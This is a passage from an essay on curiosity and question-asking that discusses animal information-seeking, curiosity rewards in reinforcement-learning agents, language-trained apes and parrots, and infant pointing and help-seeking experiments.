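In *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, Carruthers also leaves questions out of his account of curiosity, partly because learning is often gradual. A rat pup in a new maze gets to know it bit by bit, and explores less as it does. But a question like "What is near here?" seems to be either answered or not. If so, the first corner the pup sniffed should have answered it. A defender of the questioning account can reply that people usually mean something more specific. A hungry visitor who asks what is nearby wants to hear about restaurants, and a list of restaurants can be more or less complete. Carruthers answers that the pup's question would then have to be something like which landmarks it needs to know to get around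 well enough, and he doubts that rats, let alone bees, think anything so complicated.

He may be giving up on simple questions too soon. An animal that has narrowed the food down from four tubes to two has partly answered "Where is the food?", and the question has not changed. The alternatives for "What is around here?" are less obvious, so the objection works better for open-ended exploration than for the tube task.

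His other main reason concerns choice. Someone who meets a bear may be both afraid of it and curious what it will do, and has to decide whether to stay and watch. Many psychologists think the brain makes such decisions by comparing how good or bad the options seem. The bear's approach can seem bad, but it is unclear what it would mean for the question "What will the bear do?" to seem good. The person could consider how rewarding having the answer would be, but that looks like a thought about their own future knowledge.

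On the motoric account, the ignorance signal directly triggers tendencies to pay attention, approach, sniff or handle. The brain predicts what these actions would be like and what would follow from them. The animal finds these predictions attractive, either innately or because similar actions have led to rewarding discoveries before, and this attraction can compete with fear or hunger. Learning is itself rewarding and weakens the ignorance signal, so the urge fades. Carruthers thinks this process works without a question, although one could describe the animal as implicitly asking one throughout.

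Carruthers suggests that children could learn to ask questions much as they learn other investigative actions. An adult reading a story says, "What will little bear do?" and turns the page, and the child finds out. Because words of that form led to a discovery, the child becomes more likely to use them when curious. Children can also watch adults ask each other questions and see what they gain by it, though he thinks this requires some understanding of language and of other people's minds.

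A question would then be a bit like a sniff, something a creature does when it lacks information because doing so has worked before. That makes it easier to attribute curiosity to bees, but leaves more to explain about why a creature asks "where" and not "who". The capuchins peeked when information was missing, but not from the side where they could find it, which fits a general urge to look quite well. They might instead have had a specific question and been bad at working out how to answer it.

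Nagel doubts that a reaction to something unfamiliar can account for all curiosity. The objection was aimed at Carruthers's earlier work, but it applies here too. A sealed envelope on the hall table looks the same after three days, while curiosity about its contents keeps growing. Rats will cross an electrified floor to explore a new area. Carruthers suggests that curiosity, like mind-wandering, can also start from within, when a passing thought prompts a prediction that the ignorance signal outweighs. He admits that this kind of curiosity is harder for his theory to explain.

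### Paying for useless news

In most of the searches described so far, an animal could use the information to get food. Some experiments remove this motive by offering information about a reward that the animal cannot influence. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009) found that macaques waiting for a drink of water wanted to know in advance how big it would be.

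*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a follow-up in which each monkey chose one of three coloured targets by looking at it, then saw a shape, and then received a large or small drink. One target always led to a shape that revealed the size of the drink, a second did so half the time, and a third never did. The monkeys strongly preferred the first target to the second, and preferred the second to the third.

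Monkeys in a 2015 experiment at the University of Rochester also gave up about 25% of their water to learn the result of a gamble early. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* reports that one monkey was willing to give up juice worth 16% of the average expected reward. People doing a similar task for money would give up 17%. In another experiment that Nagel describes, monkeys gave up more the closer a gamble was to 50-50, where the result carries the most information.

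Pigeons make a much worse bargain. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* describes a typical experiment in which a pigeon chooses between two options.

| Option | What appears for 10 seconds | Chance of food afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | Red light (20% of the time) | 100% |
| Informative | Blue light (80% of the time) | 0% |
| Uninformative | Green light (20% of the time) | 50% |
| Uninformative | Yellow light (80% of the time) | 50% |

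In 100 choices, the informative option yields food about 20 times and the uninformative one about 50 times. Pigeons still tend to prefer the informative option, though they cannot change the outcome once they have chosen. According to *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*, pigeons and starlings choose it even when it gives 80% less food, while rats will give up at least 20% of their food for it. Starlings have preferred informative options with a 5% chance of food to uninformative ones with a 50% chance.

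Conditioning could explain these choices even if the animals don't value information for its own sake. Because food always follows the red light, the pigeon comes to like the light and will work to make it appear. The blue light should put it off just as much, but according to *Inhibition and paradoxical choice*, most explanations assume that the animal ignores it. A pigeon that ignores blue is in effect comparing a light that is always followed by food with lights that are followed by it half the time, so it would choose the informative option.

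Researchers can separate the two explanations by testing whether animals want bad news. An animal that wants to end its uncertainty should value a signal that no food is coming as much as a signal that food is coming. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that pigeons show little interest in the informative option when only the bad outcome has a clear signal. Rats still prefer that option. The best evidence for something like human curiosity comes from macaques. They want information more when they are more uncertain, and some of their dopamine neurons respond to information as well as to water. Both mechanisms could operate in the same animal.

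Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, tested the conditioning explanation on a species that learns by conditioning but is only distantly related to birds and mammals. Eight goldfish chose between two sides of a tank. Either choice led to food half the time, after a five-second delay. Coloured circles appeared on both sides but predicted whether food was coming on only one. Each fish made more than 500 choices over 30 days, and as a group they developed no preference for the informative side.

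The fish stayed near the feeder when food was certain and swam away when none was coming, so they had learned what the circles meant. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that conditioning alone is not enough to produce the preference in goldfish, and that birds and mammals may therefore have a special information-seeking mechanism. But conditioning predicts a preference only if the animal finds the good signal especially attractive and mostly ignores the bad one. In later tests, the fish chose the signal for certain food over a signal for a 50% chance only 46% of the time, and the signal for no food over the 50% signal only 17% of the time. Since the goldfish avoided the bad signal and were not especially attracted to the good one, conditioning theory could have predicted their indifference.

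Another explanation is that a preference for early information would normally be useful in the wild, where a bird that learns early that a hunt will fail can give up and look for food elsewhere. In the laboratory, the bird has to wait anyway. Uncertainty may also be unpleasant in itself. In experiments at Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, mice were more likely to choose information the longer they had to wait for a drink. The preference for early information has limits, however. *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food* reports that hungry pigeons would rather get food sooner than learn sooner whether it is coming.

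None of these results distinguishes between the three accounts of curiosity. A monkey that gives up juice to see an informative shape might want to know how big its drink will be, have that question in mind, or just like looking at such shapes.

### Rewarding a machine for surprise

Engineers have built a drive for information into machines, where we can see exactly what the drive consists of. In reinforcement learning, an AI agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. An agent can learn a lot about something this way without any curiosity or drive to find out more. Nagel's example is AlphaZero, which became better than any human at chess through a reward for winning and a penalty for losing.

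This works less well when rewards are rare. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a labyrinth of 99 rooms, and by one estimate an agent acting at random would reach the first reward once in 500,000 attempts. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, scored no points after a million rounds of training, while an average human scores about 4,700. Agents that also receive a reward for surprise do much better.

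In 2017 the computer scientist Deepak Pathak and colleagues published one of the best-known methods for doing this, which Nagel discusses at length. The agent predicts what will happen when it acts, and its curiosity reward depends on how wrong the prediction is:

r = (η / 2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here *r* is the curiosity reward for one action, and *s′* is the situation that follows it. The term φ(s′) is a list of numbers describing the features of that situation, and φ̂(s′) is the list that the agent predicted from the previous situation and its action. The double bars and the square mean that the agent subtracts one list from the other, squares each difference and adds up the results. The constant η (eta) sets how much curiosity counts.

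Suppose one feature is 1 if a door is open and 0 if it is closed, and another does the same for whether a light is on. The agent pushes the door and predicts (0, 1), so it expects the door to stay closed and the light to stay on. The door opens, so the actual values are (1, 1). The squared differences are 1 and 0, and the reward is η/2. The agent then updates its predictions, so pushing the same door earns it less next time. Once it can predict everything in a room, it earns no more curiosity reward there and does better to go elsewhere.

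Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors fails when something stays unpredictable however much the agent learns. Suppose the agent can toss a coin and records heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the squared error is always 0.25. The rewards for exploring corridors and doors shrink as the agent learns, but the reward for tossing the coin stays the same. An agent with no other reward could end up only tossing the coin. Random static on a television screen or leaves moving in the wind can trap an agent in the same way.

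Pathak and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing the features carefully. They trained a network to infer an agent's action from the situations before and after it. The network has to represent things that the agent controls or that affect the agent, but it can ignore static and leaves. The method doesn't help if the agent controls the source of the noise. Later agents of this type could still get stuck if they had a television that changed to a random channel whenever they acted.

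Another approach is to reward an agent for improving its predictions rather than for making errors. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, argues that static is boring because nobody can get better at predicting it, and that a dark room is boring because there is nothing left to learn. An agent rewarded for improvement would soon lose interest in the coin. But improvement is hard to measure. An agent that turns from fluttering leaves to a blank wall will make much better predictions without having learned anything.

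People sometimes fall into similar traps, such as flipping through television channels. Nagel describes an experiment in which participants alone in a room could pass the time by clicking pens. Some pens gave an electric shock, some did not, and for others the outcome was uncertain. In four minutes, people clicked on average about four uncertain pens, fewer than two safe ones, and about one that was sure to shock them. Nagel points out that clicking a pen reveals something lasting about that pen, which may be why people don't toss coins all day to see how they land.

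Nagel takes all this as support for the view that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, because surprise usually leads to learning. But Pathak's reward is little more than a subtraction, and it involves no concept of knowledge and no question. A drive for information can evidently be very simple. If such an agent had a button that made a person say something about the agent's surroundings, it could learn to press the button repeatedly without being prompted, which might look like asking. But it would get more reward from unpredictable nonsense than from truths it had already learned to expect.

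## Whether apes and parrots taught to use symbols ask questions

Apes will search for missing food, and some have spent years with people who could have told them where to look. From the 1960s onwards, psychologists taught several apes to use hand signs, plastic tokens or lexigrams, which are abstract symbols on a keyboard or board that each stand for a word. Trainers asked these language-trained apes many questions, but it is surprisingly hard to establish whether any of the apes asked questions themselves.

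### Where the claim comes from

The boldest version of the claim that apes never ask questions is in Jordania's book *Who Asked the First Question?* (2006), which Holbo quotes at length. Jordania relied on published reports of other people's work with apes. The psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised the signing chimpanzee Washoe in Nevada, and the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied another, Nim, at Columbia University. Both chimpanzees had question words such as "who", "what" and "where" in their vocabularies. But according to Jordania, only the humans asked questions in the published conversations. When an ape began a conversation, it made a statement such as "Bird there" or a request such as "Tickle me".

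Jordania's evidence is better for some apes than for others. Washoe's failure to ask questions is informative because the Gardners had wanted her to learn to ask them as well as answer them. For Kanzi, a bonobo who communicated with lexigrams, Jordania could say only that the researchers never seemed to have claimed that he asked any. One commenter on Holbo's essay thought the absence of such claims was strong evidence in itself, because a question from an ape would have been a much bigger discovery than another count of its vocabulary, and anyone who recorded one had good reason to publish it.

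Sarah is the best-known example, but her case is weaker than it looks. The Premacks wrote in a 1983 book that she never asked her trainers anything. In a 1972 article, they had suggested that a chimpanzee that already understood interrogatives might ask "My food is ?" if its food was missing. But "Sarah was never put in a situation that might induce such interrogation," they wrote, because it was easier to teach her to answer questions.

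Sarah's trainers left after every lesson, so she had something to ask about. But her lessons had prepared her to answer questions rather than ask them, and she could have asked only if the right tokens were within reach when the trainers left. Her silence is therefore weak evidence about whether she could have learned to ask.

### What signing apes sign about

Counting everything an ape signs is more reliable than relying on what its trainers remember. In *Recent Use of Signs by Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in Interactions With Humans*, the psychologist Esteban Rivas (2005) analysed everything that five chimpanzees, including Washoe, signed in 22 hours of video with people they knew well. The chimpanzees mostly signed to request objects and actions, though they also named things and answered questions.

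Any count of this kind can miss rare questions. Suppose a researcher recorded 500 unprompted utterances and found no questions among them. If one unprompted utterance in 100 were normally a question, a sample this size would contain none only about once in 150 tries. If the rate were one in 500, it would contain none more than a third of the time. These figures treat each utterance as independent, but apes often repeat themselves, so the real uncertainty is greater. Rivas's results suggest that questions were at most a small part of what these chimpanzees signed, but they can't show that no chimpanzee ever asks one.

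Nim's record is similar. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) analysed more than 19,000 of his multi-sign utterances. The most common included "play me", "tickle me" and "more eat". None of his 25 most frequent two-sign or 25 most frequent three-sign combinations contained a question word.

Terrace and colleagues then examined three and a half hours of video and found that 87% of Nim's utterances came directly after something his teacher had signed. Of these, 39% only repeated some or all of the teacher's signs, compared with 18% of the utterances of children at a similar stage. Nim also signed at the same time as his teacher in 71% of the utterances they checked for overlap. Someone who asks a question and wants an answer has to stop and attend to it, which Nim seldom seems to have done.

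Kanzi learned more than 300 symbols, many of them without formal lessons, but he too used them mainly to get things. The psychologists Patricia Greenfield and Sue Savage-Rumbaugh classed about 96% of his utterances as requests. That figure alone doesn't rule out questions, since a question is a kind of request, but it does mean that few of his utterances were the remarks about the world that make up much of human conversation.

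### Lana asks for a name

The most detailed record of a possible question from an ape concerns Lana, a chimpanzee who communicated in the 1970s through a keyboard of lexigrams. A computer logged every message, so there is little doubt about which symbols she produced, but what she meant by them is still very uncertain.

*The Yerkish Language* (von Glasersfeld, 1975) describes the artificial language used by the chimpanzee Lana. A message that began with a question mark was a question, one that began with an arrow, which researchers translated as "please", was a request, and one that began with neither was a statement. The other symbols kept the same order in all three. The request "Please machine give piece of banana" made a dispenser release some banana even if nobody was there.

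On 6 May 1974, a trainer, Tim Gill, came in with a bowl, a metal can and a cardboard box. Lana had recently learned the symbols for "bowl" and "can", but not one for "box". While she watched, Gill put a sweet in the box. Lana responded with "? Tim give Lana this can". Gill gave her the empty can, and she discarded it. She asked for the can again, then twice for the bowl, which was also empty. She then produced "? Tim give Lana name-of this".

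Gill told Lana that the name was "box". She replied "yes", paused briefly and asked him for the box. When he gave it to her, she ripped it open and ate the sweet.

Lana began seven messages in this conversation with a question mark. Five were requests for the can, the bowl or the box, and one broke off after the name of a technician who wasn't there. We therefore can't tell from the question mark whether she was asking for information. She may have used it to make requests, much as an English speaker does with "Will you give me the can?".

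Jordania discusses another of Lana's messages, "? You move food into room", which she produced when the food machine was broken. He found it odd that an ape would question a machine, which couldn't answer, but never a person. But she was probably addressing a person, because messages to the machine called it "machine", and she used "you" for Gill in another conversation. The message also looks like a request for food, which someone could have satisfied by bringing the food in without telling her anything.

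"? Tim give Lana name-of this" is harder to explain in this way. Nobody had taught Lana to say it, and the grammar's designers had not classified a name as something one could give. She produced it after failing to get the sweet with the words she knew, addressed it to someone who knew the missing word, and used his answer almost at once. If she understood what she was asking for, she went through all five steps of asking a question.

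She may not have understood it. Her trainers had been holding up containers and asking her "? What name-of this", so "name-of this" was familiar. She could have been trying out different endings for "Tim give Lana", or using the phrase to refer to an object she had no word for. In either case she wanted the box, and Gill happened to supply a word that helped her get it.

Terrace and colleagues thought that Lana's ordinary messages were mostly memorised sequences in which she changed the name of the thing she wanted. They compared these messages to the sequences pigeons learn when trained to peck four colours in a fixed order. This reasonably explains "please machine give apple", but works less well for a new combination that got her a word instead of food. More trials with unfamiliar objects would help. If Lana asked for names only when she lacked them, and then used them correctly, it would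 be hard to argue that she was just trying out phrases.

### Stories about Washoe and Kanzi

Two films of Washoe give little support to the idea that she asked questions. In the longer one, Terrace and colleagues counted 155 utterances, 35 of which contained more than one sign. All 35 followed a similar utterance or a prompt from her teacher. In one scene, Beatrix Gardner signs "what time now?" and Washoe answers "time eat", repeating part of the question.

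Roger Fouts, a psychologist who worked with Washoe for decades, tells a more suggestive story in his memoir *Next of Kin* (1997). After Washoe's infant died, she greeted Fouts by signing "baby" with a questioning look, and he told her that the baby was dead. She may have wanted to know what had happened to the baby, or she may have been asking Fouts to bring it back. Her one sign fits both interpretations equally well, and she had nowhere to go and nothing to fetch that would have shown which she meant.

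Kanzi's best-known question is a little easier to assess. In Science News' *A 'talking' ape's death signals the end of an era*, biological anthropologist Barbara King recalls meeting him in the late 1990s. She had brought him a ball but told him only that she had a present, and he could see its small, round outline in her jeans pocket. He pointed to the symbol for "egg" on his board and then to the one for "question".

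The evidence that Kanzi was asking something depends on the symbol for "question", and on whether he used it differently from "please" or "give". If he had pointed only to "egg", he could have been naming the object or demanding it. King's story describes one occasion, and she had already drawn his attention to the present. It would help to know how often he used the "question" symbol when he could see an object clearly, and whether he still asked for an egg after learning that it was a ball. Without those comparisons, the story makes it plausible that Kanzi asked a question but doesn't come close to proving it.

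### Alex asks about colours

Alex, an African grey parrot, is often said to have asked questions, unlike the apes. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg taught him to label objects, colours and shapes with English words. She writes in *Inside Dr. Pepperberg's Lab* that he learned "carrot" by asking people what they were eating, and then "orange" by asking what colour the carrot was. He learned "gray" by looking in a mirror and asking, "What color?" She adds that he learned several other labels by repeatedly questioning his trainers, but doesn't say how many questions he asked.

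IFLScience's *You Be Good I Love You* gives a fuller version of the mirror story, based on the recollection of a student, Kathy Davidson. In 1980, Alex leaned towards his reflection and asked, "What's that?" Davidson told him that it was him and that he was a parrot. He then asked, "What color?" and she told him he was a grey parrot. He could have asked the same questions about a picture of another parrot, so the story doesn't show that he recognised his reflection, although people sometimes treat it as evidence that he was aware of himself.

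"What color?" was probably not a request for an object. Alex used "Want" to request objects, as in "Want grape", and a colour is not something that Davidson could hand to him. His training also makes a request less likely. In *A Review of the Model/Rival (M/R) Technique for Training Interspecies Communication*, Pepperberg explains that the parrot watched one trainer ask another questions about an object, such as "What color?", and hand over the object if the answer was correct. Alex would therefore have seen the person who answered receive the object from the person who asked.

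Imitation is a more serious alternative. In the same training, Alex often heard people ask "What color?" about things he was looking at, so he might have repeated the phrase when he saw something interesting. Pepperberg describes a radio recording in which he repeated such questions freely. She held up a toy and asked him what colour it was, and he replied, "What shape?" She told him and repeated her question. He then asked what the toy was made of, how many there were and, again, what shape it was. He answered "I'm sorry…orange!" only after she threatened to leave.

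Alex had no obvious need to ask for the shape a second time, since Pepperberg had just told him. He may have been bored or enjoyed making her talk. Either way, he could produce well-formed questions without wanting the answers. The new labels are better evidence, because he learned them from the replies and later used them. But a parrot that repeated "What color?" at random would sometimes do so in front of an unfamiliar colour, hear a new word and learn it. Ruling this out would require knowing whether Alex asked about unfamiliar colours more often than about colours he could already name.

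Some of Alex's requests for objects may also have been attempts to get information. Whenever a new student joined the laboratory, he demanded one toy or food after another and threw each one down almost immediately. Pepperberg thinks he was checking that the student knew the same words as he did, as a wild parrot might do with a newcomer to its flock. If she is right, "Want X" worked a bit like an exam question. But he may just have enjoyed watching someone fetch things.

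*Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication*, a review by Pepperberg, also states that Alex used the labels he knew to request new ones. His case is stronger evidence than Lana's because he did this for several labels, but nobody has shown how selective his questions were. Griffin and Athena, two parrots Pepperberg trained later, do not seem to have learned to do this. Alex was the only bird in the laboratory for 15 years, and people talked to him for about ten hours a day. The later parrots had less contact of this kind, and Griffin's early training was partly different.

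### Do apes know that others know things?

The best recent evidence against Jordania's explanation, that apes do not recognise other individuals as sources of information, is an experiment in which bonobos had information that a human needed.

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three male bonobos: Kanzi, Nyota and Teco. Each bonobo sat across a table from Townrow and watched another experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A barrier stood between Townrow and the cups, but on some trials he could watch through a window in it. The barrier was then removed, and Townrow spent ten seconds looking at the cups and wondering aloud where the food was. If he chose the right cup, the bonobo got the food.

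Each bonobo had 24 trials with the window and 24 without it. The bonobos pointed to the food more often, and sooner, when Townrow had not seen where it was. The odds of pointing when he knew were 0.29 times the odds when he did not. For example, a bonobo that pointed on 70% of trials when he did not know would point on about 40% when he did. They usually pointed to the right cup. In a further test, Nyota pointed more when someone who did not know where the food was sat there than when nobody was present, so he was not just reaching for the food.

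The study tested only three bonobos, and the effect may not hold for all of them. The primatologist Catherine Crockford, who called the study a valuable contribution, told Michigan Public (2025) that "at least two of three" communicated more with an ignorant partner. Her earlier work gives some support, since wild chimpanzees made more warning calls about a snake when members of their group seemed unaware of it.

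Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, suggests that the bonobos could have succeeded without understanding that the experimenter didn't know where the food was. They could have learned when pointing helps them get food. Before the test, they had many trials in which the experimenter saw the food being hidden and gave it to them whether or not they pointed. The test trials in which he could see through a window were almost the same, so they had little reason to point. When he could not see, he would find the food on only about a third of the trials without their help, so they had more reason to point.

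Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned this during the test. But the bonobos could have learned long before that pointing gets results from people, and Kanzi had lived with people for over 40 years. Tauzin and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by using a task that apes had not practised. The apes in that study could adjust how they pointed but, unlike human infants, did not do so to help someone who lacked information.

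The other criticism, made by Royka and Santos (2025) in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, is more directly relevant to questions. They ask the reader to imagine being chained in a dungeon with the key just outside the window. If a stranger walked past, the prisoner would bang on the window and point to the key without having any idea what the stranger knew. Likewise, the bonobos may have pointed because they had no expectation about what Townrow would do, not because they thought he was ignorant.

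Royka and Santos suggest testing whether a bonobo can predict what a person who lacks information will do. The bonobo might, for example, expect the person to look for information, or be surprised if the person found food on the first try among 50 hiding places. An animal that expected others to seek information they lacked would understand an important reason for asking questions.

Townrow and Krupenye's bonobos had to tell that someone else lacked information that they had. An asker, however, has to think that someone else has information that it lacks. Apes have done well in some experiments of roughly this kind, where they avoided food that they could see a competitor knew about. These results may show only that apes track what others have seen, but that would often be enough to choose whom to ask.

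Jordania himself noticed another problem with his explanation. Children ask questions well before they pass the usual tests of understanding other people's beliefs, which they do at around age four, so what those tests measure can't be necessary for asking simple questions. Even if apes understand less about minds than five-year-olds do, that would not explain why they don't ask the questions two-year-olds ask.

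### Other reasons for not asking

Apes may instead see little point in exchanging information. *Gestural and symbolic development among apes and humans* reports that apes gesture mainly to request things and less often to share an experience. Chimpanzees and bonobos that used lexigrams likewise repeated people's symbols only to move some activity forward, whereas young children sometimes repeat a word to keep an adult talking.

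To ask a question, an ape also has to expect a helpful answer. *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy* describes an experiment with seven chimpanzees that had learned to find food by following a person's pointing finger. When the experimenter pointed from further away, five of them did no better than chance. In a later test, the experimenter sat nearer to the wrong box while pointing to the right one, and all seven chose wrongly. Three-year-old children made no mistakes. The chimpanzees seem to have learned to choose the box closest to the hand, without understanding the gesture as a hint from someone who knew where the food was.

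An ape that doesn't realise others are trying to inform it would have little use for a question, because it wouldn't recognise the answer as one. Chimpanzees often fail to find food under a cup that a person has pointed to, though they do better at other social tasks. *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions* (Grueneisen, Duguid and colleagues, 2017) found that chimpanzees and bonobos let a cooperative partner see their choices but hid them from a competitor. They evidently consider what others see, at least when they gain from it, but they may be slower to assume that somebody is trying to inform them.

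This explanation has limits too. Wilke, Lahiff and colleagues (2022), in *Declarative referential gesturing in a wild chimpanzee*, describe a chimpanzee showing an object to another, apparently to share attention rather than to get anything. Apes therefore don't entirely lack an interest in sharing. Even a thoroughly selfish ape could have a motive to ask where the food is, because the answer would benefit it.

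Training could account for much of Sarah's failure to ask questions. She earned rewards by answering, and nothing in her lessons made it useful to ask. If Carruthers is right that children learn to ask partly because their questions have led to discoveries, an ape whose questions never led to any would have had no chance to learn. Training is a less convincing explanation for Washoe, whose teachers hoped for questions, and for Nim, whose caretakers raised him in a home from the age of two weeks and signed to each other as well as to him. Both could have seen people answer many questions.

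Captivity could also increase the share of requests. A captive ape depends on people for food, outings and company, so it spends much of its time requesting them. It may also have little to ask about if every day is the same. But captivity gives it unusually good reasons to ask some questions, because its keepers know where the food is and when they will be back. Wild apes are hard to use as a comparison, because researchers know much less about which of their gestures and calls would count as questions.

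Researchers may have missed questions or recorded them as something else. Users of American Sign Language often mark a question with their eyebrows, which a list of hand signs would leave out. Nim's teachers whispered his signs into a tape recorder while looking after him, so they could easily have overlooked a facial expression. Terrace and colleagues then sorted many of his combinations by relations such as agent and action, which would not distinguish a question from a statement. Even Pepperberg says she thought little of Alex's questions until a colleague told her that apes did not ask any.

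Rivas worked from video, which makes it easier to check what an ape did. But a coder who sees a chimpanzee sign "apple" still has to decide whether it wants an apple or wants to know if there are any. Most coders will reasonably assume it wants an apple. They could miss a few questions this way, but they are unlikely to miss many of the kinds children ask, such as where someone has gone or what an unfamiliar object is called.

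The most promising of these explanations seems to be that apes have only a weak expectation of being told things, and that training weakens it further. This fits the findings that apes search well for themselves, ignore other individuals' hints and use symbols mainly to get people to do things. It also allows for an occasional exception such as Lana, whose trainers had spent days telling her the names of containers that held sweets. None of this shows that apes could not learn to ask.

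### Trying the Premacks' experiment

The Premacks' scenario of a missing meal would be a good start, but a chimpanzee that produced "where food" might just be demanding food. To distinguish a question from a demand, an experimenter would need to control what the chimpanzee knew, what its keepers knew and what the keepers could do about the missing meal.

Suppose that a chimpanzee understands symbols for "where" and for four cupboards. Its food is in one of the cupboards instead of the usual place, and the chimpanzee may open only one. Two keepers are nearby, but only one watched someone hide the food, and they swap roles from day to day. Neither can fetch the food. They can reply only by lighting up a symbol on a screen, so they cannot give the answer away by glancing at a cupboard. On some days the chimpanzee also sees where the food goes.

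| What to observe | If the chimpanzee is demanding food | If it is asking where the food is |
|---|---|---|
| How often it uses "where food" after seeing the hiding | As often as when it did not see | Much less often |
| Which keeper it addresses | Either one | Usually the one who watched |
| What it does after a true answer | Keeps demanding food | Opens the cupboard the keeper named |
| What it does if a keeper replies "don't know" | Keeps demanding food from that keeper | Asks the other keeper or searches |

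With four cupboards, a chimpanzee that ignored the answers would open the right one about a quarter of the time, and would have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of choosing correctly on at least 8 of 12 days. The experimenter would also have to mask the smell of the food and check that the chimpanzee did no better than chance on days when nobody replied.

A first stage should test whether the chimpanzee can use answers it has not asked for. A keeper would volunteer the name of the right cupboard, and the chimpanzee would have to go there. If it could not, its failure to ask would be uninformative, because no answer could have helped it. If it could use answers but still never asked, the difficulty would more likely lie in asking.

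The second stage would test the effect of training. The chimpanzee would watch one person ask another where something was, get an answer and find it, much as Alex watched his trainers. Nobody would reward the chimpanzee for using the question itself. If several chimpanzees began to ask only after watching this, Sarah's failure to ask questions was probably due more to her lessons than to any limit on what chimpanzees can understand. If they asked selectively but addressed both keepers equally, they probably wanted the information but weren't keeping track of who had it.

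A chimpanzee could still learn a useful routine from repeated success with food. The most informative trials would therefore come later, when a favourite toy, say, or the usual morning trainer went missing for the first time. The experimenter would not prompt a question. If the chimpanzee asked an informed keeper where the trainer was and then went to wait at the door the keeper named, a wish for food would not explain its behaviour.

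## How children ask questions and use the answers

Without special training, young children do much of what that experiment would test for in a chimpanzee. They ask what things are called, where people have gone and why things happen, and if a reply doesn't answer the question, they often ask again. They start using question words at around age two, but may start requesting information with hand gestures a year earlier.

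### Pointing before words

Infants begin to point shortly before their first birthday. Psychologists have usually interpreted this as a demand for an object or an attempt to share an interest in it. Southgate, van Maanen and Csibra (2007), in *Infant pointing*, suggested that infants might instead be asking roughly "What's that?" to get adults to say something about the object, as adults tend to do when an infant points.

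If infants point to ask for information, they should point more for adults who know things. Begus and Southgate tested this with 16-month-olds in *Infant pointing serves an interrogative function* (2012). Some infants met an experimenter who clearly knew about familiar objects, while others met one who got their names wrong. When the infants then saw unfamiliar objects, they pointed to them significantly more for the knowledgeable experimenter. A second experiment confirmed that this was because of her apparent competence, not the way she responded to their pointing.

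Perhaps the infants just didn't enjoy sharing things with someone who talked nonsense. Infants who had no evidence about the experimenter's knowledge also pointed more than those who had heard her mislabel things, so mistakes seem to have discouraged pointing more than knowledge encouraged it. Infants might react this way because they expect adults to know the names of things, or simply because they found the experimenter strange.

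Kovács, Tauzin and colleagues (2014), in *Pointing as Epistemic Request*, varied how an adult replied when 12-month-olds pointed. Each infant sat facing an experimenter while a puppet appeared from behind a curtain and bounced for 25 seconds. If the infant pointed, the experimenter looked back and forth between the infant and the puppet. With half of the 32 infants, she smiled, nodded and said the Hungarian equivalent of "uh-huh". With the others, she reacted to the puppet with surprise, delight, disgust or fright, which gave the infant information about it. The infants who got this information pointed on 83% of trials, compared with 64% for the other group. Both groups had pointed equally often on the first two trials, so the replies probably caused the difference.

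Disgust and fright are also more entertaining than a nod, so in a second experiment, with 32 other infants, the experimenter gave both groups equally varied replies. She named each toy with either a word that infants of that age usually know, such as "kitty", or an invented one. The infants pointed on 86% of trials when they heard invented words and on 67% when they heard familiar ones.

This is good evidence that new information keeps infants pointing, but it seems to conflict with Begus and Southgate's experiment, in which wrong names for familiar objects made infants point less. The toys in the Hungarian experiment were unusual, such as a cat in boots and a ball with spines, so the infants may have accepted the new words as special names for them. Or they may have pointed again because they were surprised to hear someone call a cat something else. They were also four months younger than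 the infants in Begus and Southgate's experiment.

Infants also point to give information. At 12 months, they point to a fallen object more often if the adult looking for it did not see it fall. Pointing looks the same whether an infant is asking for information or giving it, so the gesture alone doesn't show which the infant is doing.

### Turning to a parent

Apes in the tube task had to find the food themselves. In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016) let infants turn to someone who knew where a toy was hidden. An experimenter hid the toy under one of two boxes, either in view of a 20-month-old or behind a curtain. If the infant had seen where the toy went, the curtain then covered the boxes for 3 to 12 seconds. The infant pointed to a box, and the experimenter pushed it forward.

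Half of the eighty infants first had two training trials in which they couldn't know where the toy was. The experimenter ignored their pointing and asked the parent, who waited for the infant to make eye contact, then pushed the right box forward and said, "Here it is, look." The other infants had no such training, and their parents did not respond if they looked.

When the trained infants pointed, they chose the right box 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the untrained infants. The trained infants made fewer wrong choices but no more correct ones. For example, an infant who points correctly five times and wrongly four times scores 56%, but would score 71% if it asked for help on two of the trials it got wrong. Infants who regularly asked for help did so more often when they had not seen the object being hidden, and also after longer delays. Fourteen of the 40 trained infants never asked,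 and they also scored 56%.

Goupil and colleagues conclude that infants can monitor their own uncertainty and communicate it. But an infant who has forgotten where the toy is might turn to a parent only because neither box attracts it. Goupil and colleagues reply that the untrained infants should then also have turned to their parents more often on difficult trials. Fifteen of those infants did sometimes turn to their parents, but no more often when the trial was difficult.

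That reply counts against the idea that infants are born with a habit of turning to a parent when stuck, but they could have acquired the habit through training. They might have learned to look at the parent whenever they felt no pull towards either box, without thinking about what they knew. They probably did not learn this during the test, because they had at most two trials at each level of difficulty and did not ask more as the test went on.

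The trained infants gave as many correct answers as the untrained infants, which is also a little odd. An infant who guesses between two boxes will be right half of the time, so asking instead of guessing should have reduced the trained infants' correct answers as well as their wrong ones. The result may be due to chance, or being able to involve a parent may have made them slightly more attentive.

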